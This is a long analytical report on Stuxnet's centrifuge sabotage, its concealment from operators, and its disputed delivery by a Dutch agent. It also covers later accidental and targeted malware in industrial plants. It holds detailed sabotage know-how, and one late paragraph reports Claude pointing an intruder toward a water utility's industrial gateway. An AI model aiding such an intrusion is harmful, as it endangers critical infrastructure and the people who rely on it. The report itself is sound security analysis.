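Version 0.5 attacked the shut-off valves through the S7-417 controllers, but only after the plant had been running steadily. Each cascade had to be shut down or have been running for at least three days. In addition, either one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them for a combined total of more than 297 days. The malware chose the six cascades, out of a possible eighteen, that best matched its description of the target.

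In each of the six cascades, the attack closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges, including every centrifuge in the first two and last two stages, where gas leaves the cascade. It closed none in stage ten, where fresh gas enters, so gas kept flowing in but could not get out. In the stages where it closed only some of the valves, it picked a random starting point so that different centrifuges would be affected each time. It then waited until the pressure near stage ten had risen to more than five times the expected value, or until about two hours had passed. About ten minutes later it restored normal operation and began waiting again.

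The exhaust valves described earlier should have released the excess gas. Langner thinks, though he is not certain, that Stuxnet falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the small controllers that operated those valves read any pressure as normal.

McDonald and colleagues say that five times normal pressure could do significant damage and even solidify the gas. Langner doubts that the attackers wanted to go that far. Solid uranium compound in hundreds of centrifuges would have given Iranian engineers an obvious cause to investigate, and the code monitored the centrifuges closely enough to stop before that. He thinks the attackers aimed to strain the rotors so that they would break early, often some time after the attack. The attack also depended on the layout of the cascades. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in a cascade, which would have made the attack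 useless, and the attackers must have expected such changes.

### Changing the rotor speed

Later versions of Stuxnet targeted S7-315 controllers, which gave each motor's speed as a frequency, where 1 hertz (Hz) is one turn of the rotor per second. The sabotage code counted speed readings, up to 60 a minute, while the motors ran between 807 and 1,210 Hz. It attacked when the count reached 2,299,104. The first count started at 1,187,136 and took about 13 days. Later counts started from zero and took about 27 days.

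In the first attack, the controller ordered the motors up to 1,410 Hz, or 84,600 revolutions per minute, for fifteen minutes. In the second, it ordered them down to 2 Hz and then back up to 1,064 Hz, which took fifty minutes in total. The two kinds of attack then alternated.

Kim Zetter's 2025 testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security gives different numbers for the same attack. She says Stuxnet waited 26 days before the first attack and 13 before the second, roughly the reverse of Symantec's intervals, and she gives the higher speed as 1,400 Hz. Symantec's figures are preferable because they come directly from the counter and the commands in the code. The two accounts agree on the durations of fifteen and fifty minutes and on the lower speed of 2 Hz.

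Both sets of numbers are commands to the motors, and the rotors may not have reached those speeds in time. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that at 1,410 Hz the wall of the rotor would move at 443 metres per second. The aluminium tube can withstand about 440 to 450 metres per second, so a rotor that reached this speed would probably fly apart. But fifteen minutes may have been too short to reach it. They also thought that a rotor might slow by less than 200 Hz before the slowing attack ended. Langner, by contrast, describes the centrifuges as coming almost to a stop.

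Slowing a centrifuge can also break it. A rotor vibrates strongly at certain speeds, and it must pass through them both as it slows and as it speeds up again. The Institute for Science and International Security adds that a rotor still full of gas is likely to become unbalanced and crash as it runs down. Even a centrifuge that survived would have enriched uranium poorly because, as Zetter explains, separated isotopes mix again when the rotor slows.

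### What the plant's staff saw

Stuxnet saved 21 seconds of readings, taken one second apart, and replayed them to operators in a loop throughout the valve attack. The plant's own program received the same false readings, which contained nothing that would trigger an alarm, and Stuxnet discarded any commands the program sent to the valves. Zetter testified that Stuxnet recorded normal operation for 30 days and then showed that data to the engineers. The wait before the attack was about 30 days, but the recording covered only 21 seconds.

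Analysts disagree about how the rotor attack hid the speed changes. Symantec says that Stuxnet recorded the earlier speeds and played them back to WinCC, and Zetter gives a similar account. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. In his analysis, the sabotage code suspended the plant's own program, which then stopped updating the speeds in the controller's memory, so any screen that read them kept showing the last normal values. Langner could not find a WinCC screen in the footage from Natanz, so it is unclear whether anyone there monitored rotor speed that way. The difference hardly matters to an operator, because rotor speed is normally constant and a frozen reading looks like a normal one.

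The engineers would still have noticed centrifuges breaking. Replacing them did not help, since the same controller set the speed of the new ones. An engineer who suspected the controller would connect a workstation and read the program back. If that workstation was infected, the false library removed Stuxnet's additions before STEP 7 displayed the program, and left the added parts out of any list. If she reloaded the program from her own copy, the library inserted the sabotage code again, and a later check would still have shown a clean program.

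All of this deception depended on the infected workstation. Symantec says that an engineer with a clean computer could recognise an infected controller by examining its program. Langner thought that someone who knew the right file name could have found an infected workstation by searching for it. He also suggested that a technician in the hall could have heard the sound change as 164 centrifuges slowed down and sped up again, if she had taken off her ear protection.

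The irregular damage made the fault harder to find. Attacks came weeks apart, and a centrifuge might fail well after an attack had ended. The IR-1 also had a long record of breaking down on its own, so staff could blame each failure on the machine's unreliability.

### How many centrifuges broke

The usual estimate of the damage is about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues based it on quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Iran removed and replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010, which implies that they had broken. The losses seem to have been concentrated in the plant's second module, A26. Twelve of its eighteen cascades were enriching uranium in June 2009, but only ten were by August and six by November. In February 2010 the IAEA reported that eleven cascades were disconnected. These held 1,804 centrifuges,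 though not all of them had necessarily broken.

That is a lot even for the IR-1. Officials close to the IAEA put normal breakage at up to 10 per cent a year, or about 870 of the 8,692 centrifuges then installed. Iran seems to have lost more than that in a few months.

The dates also fit this route. The first known infection at a contractor was on 23 June 2009, and the rotor attack needed about 13 days on a controller before it could begin. A copy from that wave could therefore have struck in early July at the earliest, if somebody carried it into the plant at once. It would have had to reach the controllers quickly to cause the trouble that showed by August, but the collapse between November and late January leaves time for a slower arrival and several attacks.

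None of this shows that Stuxnet was the cause. Iran may have filled A26 with badly made centrifuges, although Albright and colleagues ask why those would have taken so long to fail. They could not confirm that Natanz used either of the two makes of frequency converter that Stuxnet looked for, and even the IAEA did not know which converters were there. The first module, A24, showed no obvious widespread damage. In November 2010 President Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges", but Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm.

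Langner grew more cautious. At the end of 2010 his firm, The Langner Group, expected the next inspection to show that Stuxnet had damaged many more than the 984 centrifuges (six cascades) then under discussion. In 2013 he wrote that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a cause other than Stuxnet, though he still put the delay to Iran's programme at about two years.

In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) goes further, calling the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" and arguing that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she allows that enrichment might have grown faster without Stuxnet, but sees no setback. She thinks Iran may have gained, because it learned to protect its sites while the rest of the world believed the programme had stalled.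 According to a report quoted by Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different measures. Output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, while A26 was failing. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that Iran's stockpile grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, from 839 to 8,271 kilograms, but a five-year total can hide a setback lasting one winter. Iran could also absorb the loss. Langner estimates that in the summer of 2010 it had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock, so a thousand broken ones would have meant months of work and confusion for its engineers but would not have exhausted its spares.

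## Reports of an agent who entered Natanz as a technician

The oldest known version of Stuxnet, which attacked valves, was in circulation by November 2007. The published infection records begin in June 2009, so they cannot show how that version reached Natanz. According to press investigations from 2019 and 2024, an agent of Dutch intelligence took the code in while working at the plant as an outsider. Both investigations rely heavily on unnamed intelligence sources, and they differ on who the agent was and what he carried. The Dutch reporter Huib Modderkolk worked on both, so the second is closer to a revision of the first than to an independent check on it.

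### An Iranian mechanic with a USB drive

The first account appeared on 2 September 2019 in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* and on Yahoo News. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, wrote that the CIA and Mossad asked the AIVD, the Dutch general intelligence service, for help in 2004. The AIVD had already recruited an Iranian engineer, who later got into Natanz as a mechanic for a front company, a business that an intelligence service sets up as cover for its agents.

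NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program*, a summary of the *Volkskrant* version, reports that the AIVD created two companies as cover, with Iranian employees, a history of completed jobs, suitable references and contacts in the Iranian government. The first company never got into the plant because something about the way it was set up made the Iranians suspicious. The second was an installation company that supplied peripheral equipment, and its technician got in several times.

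On his earlier visits, the agent collected information about the computers that controlled the centrifuges, and the Americans and Israelis used it to adapt their code. Around September 2007 he came back with the code on a USB stick. The Yahoo News version is less definite about the last step. According to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel*, he either put the drive into the plant's systems himself or infected the computer of an engineer who worked there. In the second case, the engineer would have unwittingly completed the delivery.

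The visits could help explain why the code described the plant so closely yet allowed for three ways of numbering a centrifuge. A technician installing peripheral equipment might see cabinets, labels and a few drawings without obtaining the final project file. This is a guess, and stolen documents would explain the same facts.

Four intelligence sources, from the Netherlands and abroad, confirmed to *de Volkskrant* that the AIVD had contributed to the operation. One of them called the Dutch route the most important way of getting the code into Natanz, which implies there were others.

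An older newspaper story gives the account some support. Lewis (2008), in *Sabotage! Dutch-style*, quoted a report in another Dutch paper, *De Telegraaf*, that the AIVD had run a top-secret operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's weapons industry. According to the report, the service had shared information with the CIA and sabotaged deliveries of parts for missiles and launchers, and had recently recalled one of its agents because it expected an American air attack within weeks. The article came out almost two years before anyone reported Stuxnet, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. But the passage Lewis quoted does not mention Natanz or a computer virus, and Lewis, an arms control researcher, thought the agent had been in the missile and space sector.

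### A Dutch engineer and a water pump

Modderkolk published the second account in *de Volkskrant* on 8 January 2024. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) reports that the newspaper spent two years on it and spoke to dozens of people, including 19 from the AIVD and its military counterpart, the MIVD. *De Volkskrant* now said that Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer living in Dubai, had released Stuxnet at Natanz. The AIVD had recruited him in 2005. He did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife with family there.

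Unlike the mechanic, Van Sabben had a real job as his cover. He worked for TTS International, a Dubai firm that moved very large and heavy objects. According to Babel, a Ukrainian news site, this work gave him the chance to deliver special equipment to Iran. An Iranian official who checked on him would have found a genuine employer and past projects.

An obituary in The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, supports this part of the story. *Engineer who helped build the Maqta Bridge* describes a project manager who had travelled to Iran for work. It mentions a floating bridge section, pedestrian bridges for the Dubai metro and a career in heavy lifting, but no experience with control systems. He seems well suited to getting a heavy machine into a plant, but much less suited to recording how its centrifuge controllers were configured, which the 2019 account says the agent did.

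The new account also differs on what the agent carried. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* reports that, according to one of the newspaper's sources, the code was on a water pump Van Sabben installed at Natanz and could spread through the network once somebody connected the pump.

It is unclear whether he knew what he was delivering. Computable, a Dutch information technology magazine, says he probably did not know the details. His family told the newspaper that he seemed to panic around the time of the attack, which could mean that he knew, found out, or was afraid for another reason. He knew he was working for an intelligence service, but if he did not know what was in the equipment, he falls between a knowing agent and an unwitting technician, and could not have revealed the code even under questioning.

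### Where the accounts differ

| | 2019 account | 2024 account |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Unnamed Iranian engineer | Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer |
| Recruited | By 2004 | 2005 |
| Reason to enter | Technician for an AIVD front company | Engineer with a real employer in Dubai |
| Carrier | USB drive, used by him or through a plant engineer | Water pump or other equipment |
| Date | Around September 2007 | 2007 |
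| Earlier spying at the plant | Yes, over several visits | Not clear |
| His knowledge of the code | Implied | Doubtful |

The 2024 report named Van Sabben as the agent instead of the Iranian. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* explains that in 2019 the reporters had believed the agent was Iranian. Their sources may have been mistaken, or may have changed his nationality to protect him or his family. Both men may also have existed, since their recruitment dates and skills differ and *De Telegraaf* wrote in 2008 of several agents. One man could have studied the control system while another delivered equipment, but neither investigation claims this.

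Both accounts put the delivery in 2007, but outlets disagree about how long afterwards Van Sabben died. DutchNews.nl says two years and SecurityWeek says two weeks. The National reports that he was born on 31 January 1972 and died in a motorcycle accident on 16 January, two weeks before his 37th birthday. That puts his death in 2009, about sixteen months after he entered Natanz if he did so around September 2007. However, the trade magazine Cranes Today headed its notice "1972–2008".

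"Two weeks" would put the attack in early January 2009, which fits neither investigation. SecurityWeek also says he was 36 when the AIVD recruited him in 2005, but he was 33 then and 36 when he died, so its other details about him may be unreliable. Computable says he died in suspicious circumstances, but the obituary describes only an accident.

### The objection to the pump

Langner objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". This is literally true, because Stuxnet spreads as a Windows program and a pump is a motor and an impeller in a metal casing. A large pump may come with its own frequency converter or small controller, but those do not run Windows either.

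The claim that the code would spread once somebody connected the pump to the network is also hard to accept. Version 0.5 spread only inside STEP 7 project files. Later versions could spread by themselves over a local network, but the earliest one recovered was compiled in June 2009, five months after Van Sabben's death. An unknown version from 2007 might have behaved differently, but nobody has found one.

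Other summaries of the *Volkskrant* article describe something more plausible, which Langner's objection does not rule out. Aksunger (2024), in *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran*, refers only to equipment containing the malware, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Stuxnet Mystery... Dutch Engineer Disrupted Iranian Uranium Enrichment* says that Van Sabben installed contaminated equipment on water pumps. Industrial equipment often comes with items that could hold a copy of Stuxnet, such as a Windows operator panel, a service laptop, or a disc with the project file for the pump's controller. An engineer at Natanz who opened an infected project file on a workstation also used for the centrifuge controllers would have infected that workstation.

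The pump may therefore have been the reason for the visit, with a drive or file carrying the code. This would make the two accounts more consistent, because a water pump is the sort of peripheral equipment that the front company described in 2019 supplied. But no source confirms this. Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA in 2007, told the newspaper he could not confirm that pumps were used because the information was still classified. SecurityWeek leaves open whether the attackers used a pump, a USB drive or both.

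### What the AIVD and Dutch ministers knew

The AIVD knew much more in the 2019 account than in the 2024 one. According to the 2019 account, it built the front companies to get into Natanz, and in 2007 the Americans and Israelis supplied the virus and told the AIVD that the time had come. According to the 2024 account, the AIVD knew that it was helping to sabotage the Iranian nuclear programme, but not that its agent would bring in a computer virus. Better reporting may explain some of the difference, but after 2019 Dutch officials also had a reason to say they had not known, because the operation had become a political embarrassment and, in the view of some experts, an act of war.

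According to DutchNews.nl, the 2024 article also said that nobody had told Prime Minister Jan Peter Balkenende's government or the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services in secret. Computable reports that it was unclear whether Balkenende himself knew, and that he would not comment. Wim Voermans, a professor of constitutional law quoted by Leiden University (2024), found this deeply worrying because the mission could have brought the Netherlands into direct conflict with Iran.

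Wouter Scherpenisse, a doctoral researcher, was more sceptical in Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*. He argued that the AIVD could not have told ministers about the virus if it did not know about it, and that if its leaders did know, they were highly unlikely to have kept it from the ministers responsible. He added that nobody can say with certainty that the AIVD took an active part. His first point is weaker than it looks, because a service that knew it was helping to sabotage another state's nuclear programme had something to report even if it did not know about the virus.

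The Dutch government has neither confirmed nor denied either account. In October 2019 the foreign minister, Stef Blok, declined to discuss the alleged Dutch role. He did say, in answers published by the lower house of parliament as *Vragen van het lid Karabulut (SP)* (Tweede Kamer, 2019), that the AIVD had reviewed Modderkolk's book before publication to see whether it would reveal state secrets or endanger people. He also said that Iran's foreign ministry had asked the Netherlands about the newspaper report. The review does not show that the story was true, since the AIVD would have had reason to check such a book either way.

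Several parties asked again in January 2024. Hugo de Jonge, the interior minister, answered on 26 January that the government could never comment on reports about secret operations, whether correct or not, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Sneller (D66)* (2024). He left the decision to investigate to the independent body that reviews the legality of the services' work, and did not know whether it planned to do so. In reply to another party, he stressed that ministers were responsible for the services in 2007, as they were in 2024, but would not say what anyone had told the prime minister, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Six Dijkstra en Palmen* (2024). He also declined to say whether the AIVD had known about Stuxnet, or whether anyone had investigated Van Sabben's death, as the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (2024) records. Because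 the government applies this policy to true and false reports alike, its silence is not evidence for or against the reports.

### An agent in 2007 and contractors in 2009

The accounts of the agent and of the infected contractors are compatible because they concern different versions of the code. An agent who entered Natanz in 2007 would have carried version 0.5 or something close to it, whereas the five Iranian companies received later versions. According to NL Times' summary of the 2019 account, the agent brought in the first version, and the attackers then updated the code and released it at five Iranian companies in 2009 and 2010.

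The way each version spread fits this order. Version 0.5 depended on project files, so the attackers needed to start it on a computer whose projects would reach the centrifuge controllers, which somebody inside the plant could do directly. The 2009 version could spread by itself, so it was much better suited to release at a contractor. This fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because analysts had published the dates and behaviour of version 0.5 years before the 2019 article, and the reporters and their sources could have known what a plausible story needed to include.

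Some coverage merges the two periods and credits the agent with too much. DutchNews.nl says the virus halted Iran's nuclear programme, but the number of centrifuges installed at Natanz rose from 1,700 in May 2007 to about 5,400 by February 2009. The Erasmus article links the closing of valves to the loss of about a thousand centrifuges, but that estimate is for the winter of 2009 to 2010, when the newest version of Stuxnet attacked rotor speed instead. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2007 or 2008, so even if the agent delivered the code, the damage it caused is uncertain.

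### Why the attackers may have changed their method

No attacker has publicly explained the switch from delivering the code through an agent to spreading it through contractors' networks, so the reasons can only be inferred. The simplest explanation is that the agent could no longer get in, which fits the dates in either account of who he was. If he was Van Sabben, he died five months before the attackers compiled the June 2009 version. If he was the Iranian engineer, he may have been the man the AIVD recalled in 2008, although *De Telegraaf* seems to have described someone in a different industry.

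The attackers may also have wanted to avoid sending anyone back. An agent who delivers code by hand has to return with each new version, and on every visit a guard might search his bag or a manager might ask why the pump needs more work. In early 2009 Iran was adding cascades quickly, and the new attack needed to reach a different model of controller. Code carried in by the plant's ordinary contractors could keep up with the expansion without an agent having to enter, and updates could follow the same route.

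The attackers added so many ways for Stuxnet to spread that they must have expected it to spread further, which made it harder to keep secret. They may have accepted this risk because they had lost their earlier means of access, or because they wanted faster results and cared less about staying hidden.

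## Malware carried in by technicians, drives and new equipment

Stuxnet's developers designed it to reach Natanz, whoever carried it in. Malware not aimed at industrial plants has also reached control systems during routine work. In 2012 a technician brought some into an American power plant on a USB drive, and in 2018 a virus entered the chipmaker TSMC's factories inside a new machine. In 2003 a worm (malware that spreads over networks by itself) reached a nuclear plant in Ohio through a consultant's data line. Nobody on site intended harm, but each infection disabled computers, and two delayed production or a restart.

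### A turbine update in October 2012

In early October 2012 a power company told ICS-CERT (2012) that it had a virus in a turbine control system. During a scheduled outage for equipment upgrades, an outside technician had loaded software updates from a USB drive without knowing it was infected. The virus disabled about ten computers on the control network and delayed the plant's restart by about three weeks. ICS-CERT did not name the company or estimate the cost of the delay.

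The ICS-CERT newsletter describing the case was released in two versions. ICS-CERT identifies the malware as a variant of the Mariposa virus in one version and calls it only "crimeware" in the other. Crimeware is a general term for software that criminals use for theft or fraud. ICS-CERT does not suggest in either version that the malware contained anything related to turbines.

It is less clear what failed, because ICS-CERT did not say whether anyone had scanned the drive or whether the turbine computers had antivirus software. Its general advice to operators was to keep antivirus software current, manage patches and set rules for removable media, which suggests that the plant had neglected at least one of these. The timing was unlucky but not unusual. Plants save up upgrades for an outage, so outsiders bring in the most software just before the operators need every computer working for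 the restart.

The same newsletter describes a second case, at another power plant, that may help explain why cleaning ten computers took three weeks. An employee there regularly backed up control-system settings to a USB drive. When the drive began to malfunction, he asked the company's IT staff to look at it, and up-to-date antivirus software on one computer detected three pieces of malware, one of them sophisticated. ICS-CERT's team then found signs of the sophisticated malware on two engineering workstations, but not on the eleven operator stations. The plant could not run properly without the two workstations and had no backups of either, so the team copied their disks, analysed the copies elsewhere and worked out a cleaning procedure with the control system's vendor. The turbine computers may have needed the same care.

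ICS-CERT recommended cleaning a USB drive before each use, or using write-once discs. A write-once disc cannot pick up malware at one plant and take it to the next, but it will still carry any malware already in the files burned onto it.

### A new machine at TSMC

TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, is the world's largest contract chipmaker. On the evening of 3 August 2018, a virus began to spread through its factories while staff were installing a new chipmaking machine. Two days later, TSMC (2018) blamed "misoperation during the software installation process" and said that the virus had spread once the machine was on the company's network. It did not specify whether the virus came in the machine or in software that the staff added. The company's annual report for 2018 states that the new equipment contained malicious software of which TSMC was unaware, and that the company's firewall controls did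 not stop the software from spreading.

TSMC gave more detail at a news conference on 6 August, which Chen covered for the *Taipei Times*. The virus was a variant of WannaCry, a worm that normally encrypts files and demands a ransom. Staff had connected the tool without first scanning it on an isolated system, and the worm spread through the company's private network to tools at other plants. C.C. Wei, the chief executive, blamed the incident entirely on a failure to follow protocol. He denied rumours of a targeted attack, an internal agent or sabotage with a USB drive, and said the worm had encrypted no data and nobody had demanded a ransom. He would not name the tool or its supplier, so nobody outside the two companies knows how the virus got into the machine.

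Wei also explained that the tools were vulnerable because many ran Windows 7, and TSMC could install security patches only with the equipment supplier's help and while a tool was idle. Leaving a chipmaking tool idle is expensive, so patches are delayed. He said that TSMC had installed tens of thousands of tools and that new ones do not normally arrive with viruses. With that many installations, somebody will eventually skip the scan, so TSMC introduced an automated system to prevent staff from installing an unprotected tool. It also strengthened the controls between tools and between factories.

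About 80 per cent of the affected tools were working again by the afternoon of 5 August, and TSMC recorded that it had recovered all of them by 6 August. It booked a loss of NT$2,596 million, or about US$85 million. TSMC had first expected to lose 3 per cent of the quarter's revenue, then 2 per cent, which Chen converted to about $170 million. The $85 million is the better measure of what the virus cost, because the earlier estimates included chips that would merely ship late, and TSMC expected to make up those shipments in the following quarter.

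### A consultant's line into Davis-Besse

The Slammer worm reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a consultant's network connection, without anyone carrying it in. The consultant worked for the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, supplied an application that ran on a company server, and connected to FirstEnergy's corporate network over a T1 line, a leased digital telephone line. FirstEnergy's firewall blocked the kind of traffic Slammer used to spread, but the T1 line joined the network behind the firewall. On 25 January 2003, Slammer infected a server at the consultant's firm, crossed the line into the corporate network and spread from there to the plant's network, which was linked to it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission traced the infection to the T1 line in an information notice to reactor operators (NRC, 2003).

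Slammer sent 376-byte copies of itself to random addresses so fast that the site's computers could no longer communicate with one another. By 4:50 p.m. the operators had lost the Safety Parameter Display System, which shows the most important reactor readings on one screen, and it stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which was unavailable for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The worm did no deliberate damage to the computers it infected, and because it existed only in the server's memory, it disappeared when the staff shut the server down.

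FirstEnergy had received two warnings that could have prevented this. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in July 2002, six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. In February 2002 the NRC had issued a security order alerting operators to outside connections that bypass their defences. FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the order but did not tell the plant's computer engineers what they had done. Afterwards the company began to document every external connection and installed the first firewall between the corporate network and the plant.

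The NRC did not consider the event significant, because the systems that control and protect the reactor kept working. The reactor had been offline since workers found a hole in the reactor head in February 2002, and the display had an analogue backup that the worm could not affect, according to a SecurityFocus report reproduced by OODA Loop (2003). An NRC spokesman told CBS News that operators use the two lost systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, but that the systems do not formally count as safety equipment.

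Edward Markey, a Massachusetts congressman, objected in a letter to the NRC's chairman. Markey (2003) suggested that the display existed because monitoring equipment had failed in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and added that future worms "will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants". The NRC was probably right about the danger that day, but Markey's concern was about running reactors. Operators of a running reactor would have had the backup display, but they would have had to deal with any other fault without the process computer.

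### How often malware arrives by hand

Nobody seems to have counted how often people carry malware into isolated plants. The available figures are for related things, such as files blocked by antivirus software, survey answers and known spying tools. Most of these figures come from firms that sell protection against malware.

Kaspersky's industrial security team, Kaspersky ICS CERT, publishes the most regular figures. Each quarter, it reports the share of industrial control computers on which the company's products blocked a threat, broken down by where the threat came from. The table combines data from two of its reports, *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q4 2025* (2026) and *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q2 2026* (2026).

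| Quarter | Internet | Email | Removable media | Network folders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 7.99% | 3.01% | 0.33% | 0.04% |
| Q4 2025 | 7.67% | 2.76% | 0.31% | 0.04% |
| Q1 2026 | 7.88% | 2.59% | 0.26% | 0.03% |
| Q2 2026 | 7.61% | 2.84% | 0.24% | 0.02% |

Removable media are a small and shrinking source of malware, with detections on about one computer in 400 per quarter. If the latest rate applied evenly, a site with ten computers could expect roughly one such detection every ten years. This is only a rough guide, because detections probably cluster at careless sites.

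The series also leaves out much of what matters for an isolated plant. It counts only threats that Kaspersky's software recognised and stopped, so it misses malware that gets through, as the turbine technician's did. Many of the computers covered evidently have an internet connection, since the internet is the largest source of threats. Isolated machines are probably under-represented, as they were among the Stuxnet samples. Kaspersky also cautions that it cannot always tell where a blocked threat came from. The company sells antivirus software, so it has an interest in publishing large numbers of blocked threats, though a falling figure for USB drives does little to help its sales.

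Two other sources, by contrast, report increases. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 24 per cent of industrial security workers surveyed by the SANS Institute, which sells security training, named compromised removable media as an entry point, up from 15 per cent in 2025. CNews' *Количество кибератак на госучреждения в России через съемные носители в 2026 г* (2026) relays a Kaspersky claim that attacks from removable media in Russia rose by 25 per cent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Kaspersky suggests that government bodies had improved their web filtering and that attackers may have turned to drives to get around it.

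These rises don't contradict the fall in the table, because the sources measure different things. The SANS category includes engineering laptops and vendor-supplied media as well as USB drives, and the survey records what people named, not how many infections they had. The Russian claim is about government offices, and CNews gives no starting number for the 25 per cent. It is unclear whether any of the three would have counted TSMC's infected tool, which was neither a drive nor a laptop.

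The antivirus firm ESET (2021) found 17 toolkits of a rarer kind, built to cross air gaps. Four of them had come to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 used USB drives to move data in and out, and all did some form of spying. More than three quarters relied on malicious shortcut or autorun files on the drives, methods Stuxnet also used. ESET found no case, even a suspected one, of attackers using the more exotic methods that researchers have demonstrated, such as sending data by sound or radio.

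ESET's definition explains some of this. As SecurityWeek notes, ESET included only malware that sets up a hidden offline channel between an isolated network and the attacker. Spies need such a channel to get documents out, but a saboteur can succeed just by getting malware in. A technician's infected drive doesn't set up a channel either, so neither kind of attack would normally qualify. Stuxnet is on the list because it also collected information about STEP 7 projects. The count is also certainly too low. The oldest toolkit, USBStealer, dates from 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014.

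According to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*, ESET has since found that a group called GoldenJackal stole data from isolated government systems in Europe at least three times, again with USB drives. ESET too sells security software, and its press release recommends keeping such software up to date on each computer. That is sound advice against known malware, but it is of limited use against a new toolkit that might stay hidden for nine years.

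### ZionSiphon and the knowledge that sabotage needs

Unlike the malware in the three accidents, ZionSiphon was built for industrial equipment, but it would probably have done less harm. Darktrace, a British security firm, published an analysis of it in April 2026. The Hacker News' *Researchers detect ZionSiphon malware* (2026) explains that the code seems to target Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, and combines a routine for spreading on USB drives with functions meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure. A copy appeared on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, on 29 June 2025, days after the war between Israel and Iran.

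ZionSiphon never reaches the sabotage stage. It first checks whether the infected computer is in Israel, but according to DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report*, an encoding error makes the check fail even there. The malware then deletes itself.

ZionSiphon was clearly meant to spread on USB drives, but analysts disagree about whether it could have done so reliably. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* calls the USB routine the one component that works. But Dragos, an American industrial security firm, reports in *ZionSiphon* that it found immature code or logic errors in that routine too. CyberScoop notes that Dragos published no details, saying it did not want to help attackers fix the code, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Neither side describes a plant that ZionSiphon infected.

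Darktrace thought that a working version could have done real damage. Dragos and Nozomi Networks, both industrial security firms, disagree, and their case is stronger because it considers how such plants operate. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* points out that the malware adds lines such as "Chlorine_Dose=10" to configuration files whose names its author, or a language model, appears to have made up. The malware also tries to identify the chlorine level in a controller's memory by the size of the number stored there. Each plant assigns memory addresses differently, so an attacker would need the plant's own documentation. Even with a correct command, a pump built to add two parts per million of chlorine cannot add a thousand. Dragos estimates that a serious attacker would need months of research, and probably an earlier break-in to collect information.

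The malware in the three accidents needed no detailed knowledge of the machinery. A plant that depends on Windows computers can stop when they fail, so a worm that floods the network or a virus that takes three weeks to clean up can shut it down. But malware of this kind cannot control what happens to the machinery. At Davis-Besse it did not affect the reactor's protection systems, and at the power plant the turbine stayed off for longer. Stuxnet's developers wanted centrifuges to break while the screens looked normal, so they needed detailed knowledge of the cascades.

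The two kinds of threat also call for different precautions. An up-to-date scanner would probably have caught the malware at the power plant and at TSMC, and a six-month-old patch would have stopped Slammer. Neither would have stopped Stuxnet 0.5, which no scanner recognised.

An attack does not always need as much preparation as Stuxnet did. Help Net Security recounts an incident from Kaspersky's review of the second quarter of 2026 in which an intruder at an Israeli food producer switched a few refrigeration valves to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The commands were simple, and the intruder only had to know which valves would send liquid into a compressor and that the liquid would destroy it.

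Help Net Security argues that AI models may now supply this kind of knowledge. Its main example is an intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where the attacker was looking for data to steal until Anthropic's model Claude identified a gateway to the industrial network as a valuable target. The attempt to guess the gateway's passwords failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever saw anything behind it. The evidence so far is modest, but it suggests that general engineering knowledge is becoming easier to get. The invented file names in ZionSiphon show that a model cannot provide the addresses and labels used at a particular plant.

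## Attacks through vendors' software and remote service connections

A vendor can service a plant without sending anyone, by posting new software on its website for customers to download or by keeping a remote connection into the plant so that its support staff can investigate faults. Attackers have used both routes, but only the downloaded software can reach an air-gapped site, because someone can carry it in on a USB drive or laptop, while a remote connection would need a network link that the site doesn't have.

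An attacker can get malicious code into an isolated plant by breaking into a vendor's website, or into the computers where the vendor builds its software, and adding the code to an installer or update. Plant engineers who want the software download the file on a connected computer, carry it across the air gap and run it on an engineering workstation. Once inside, the malicious code has to work without the attacker's help.

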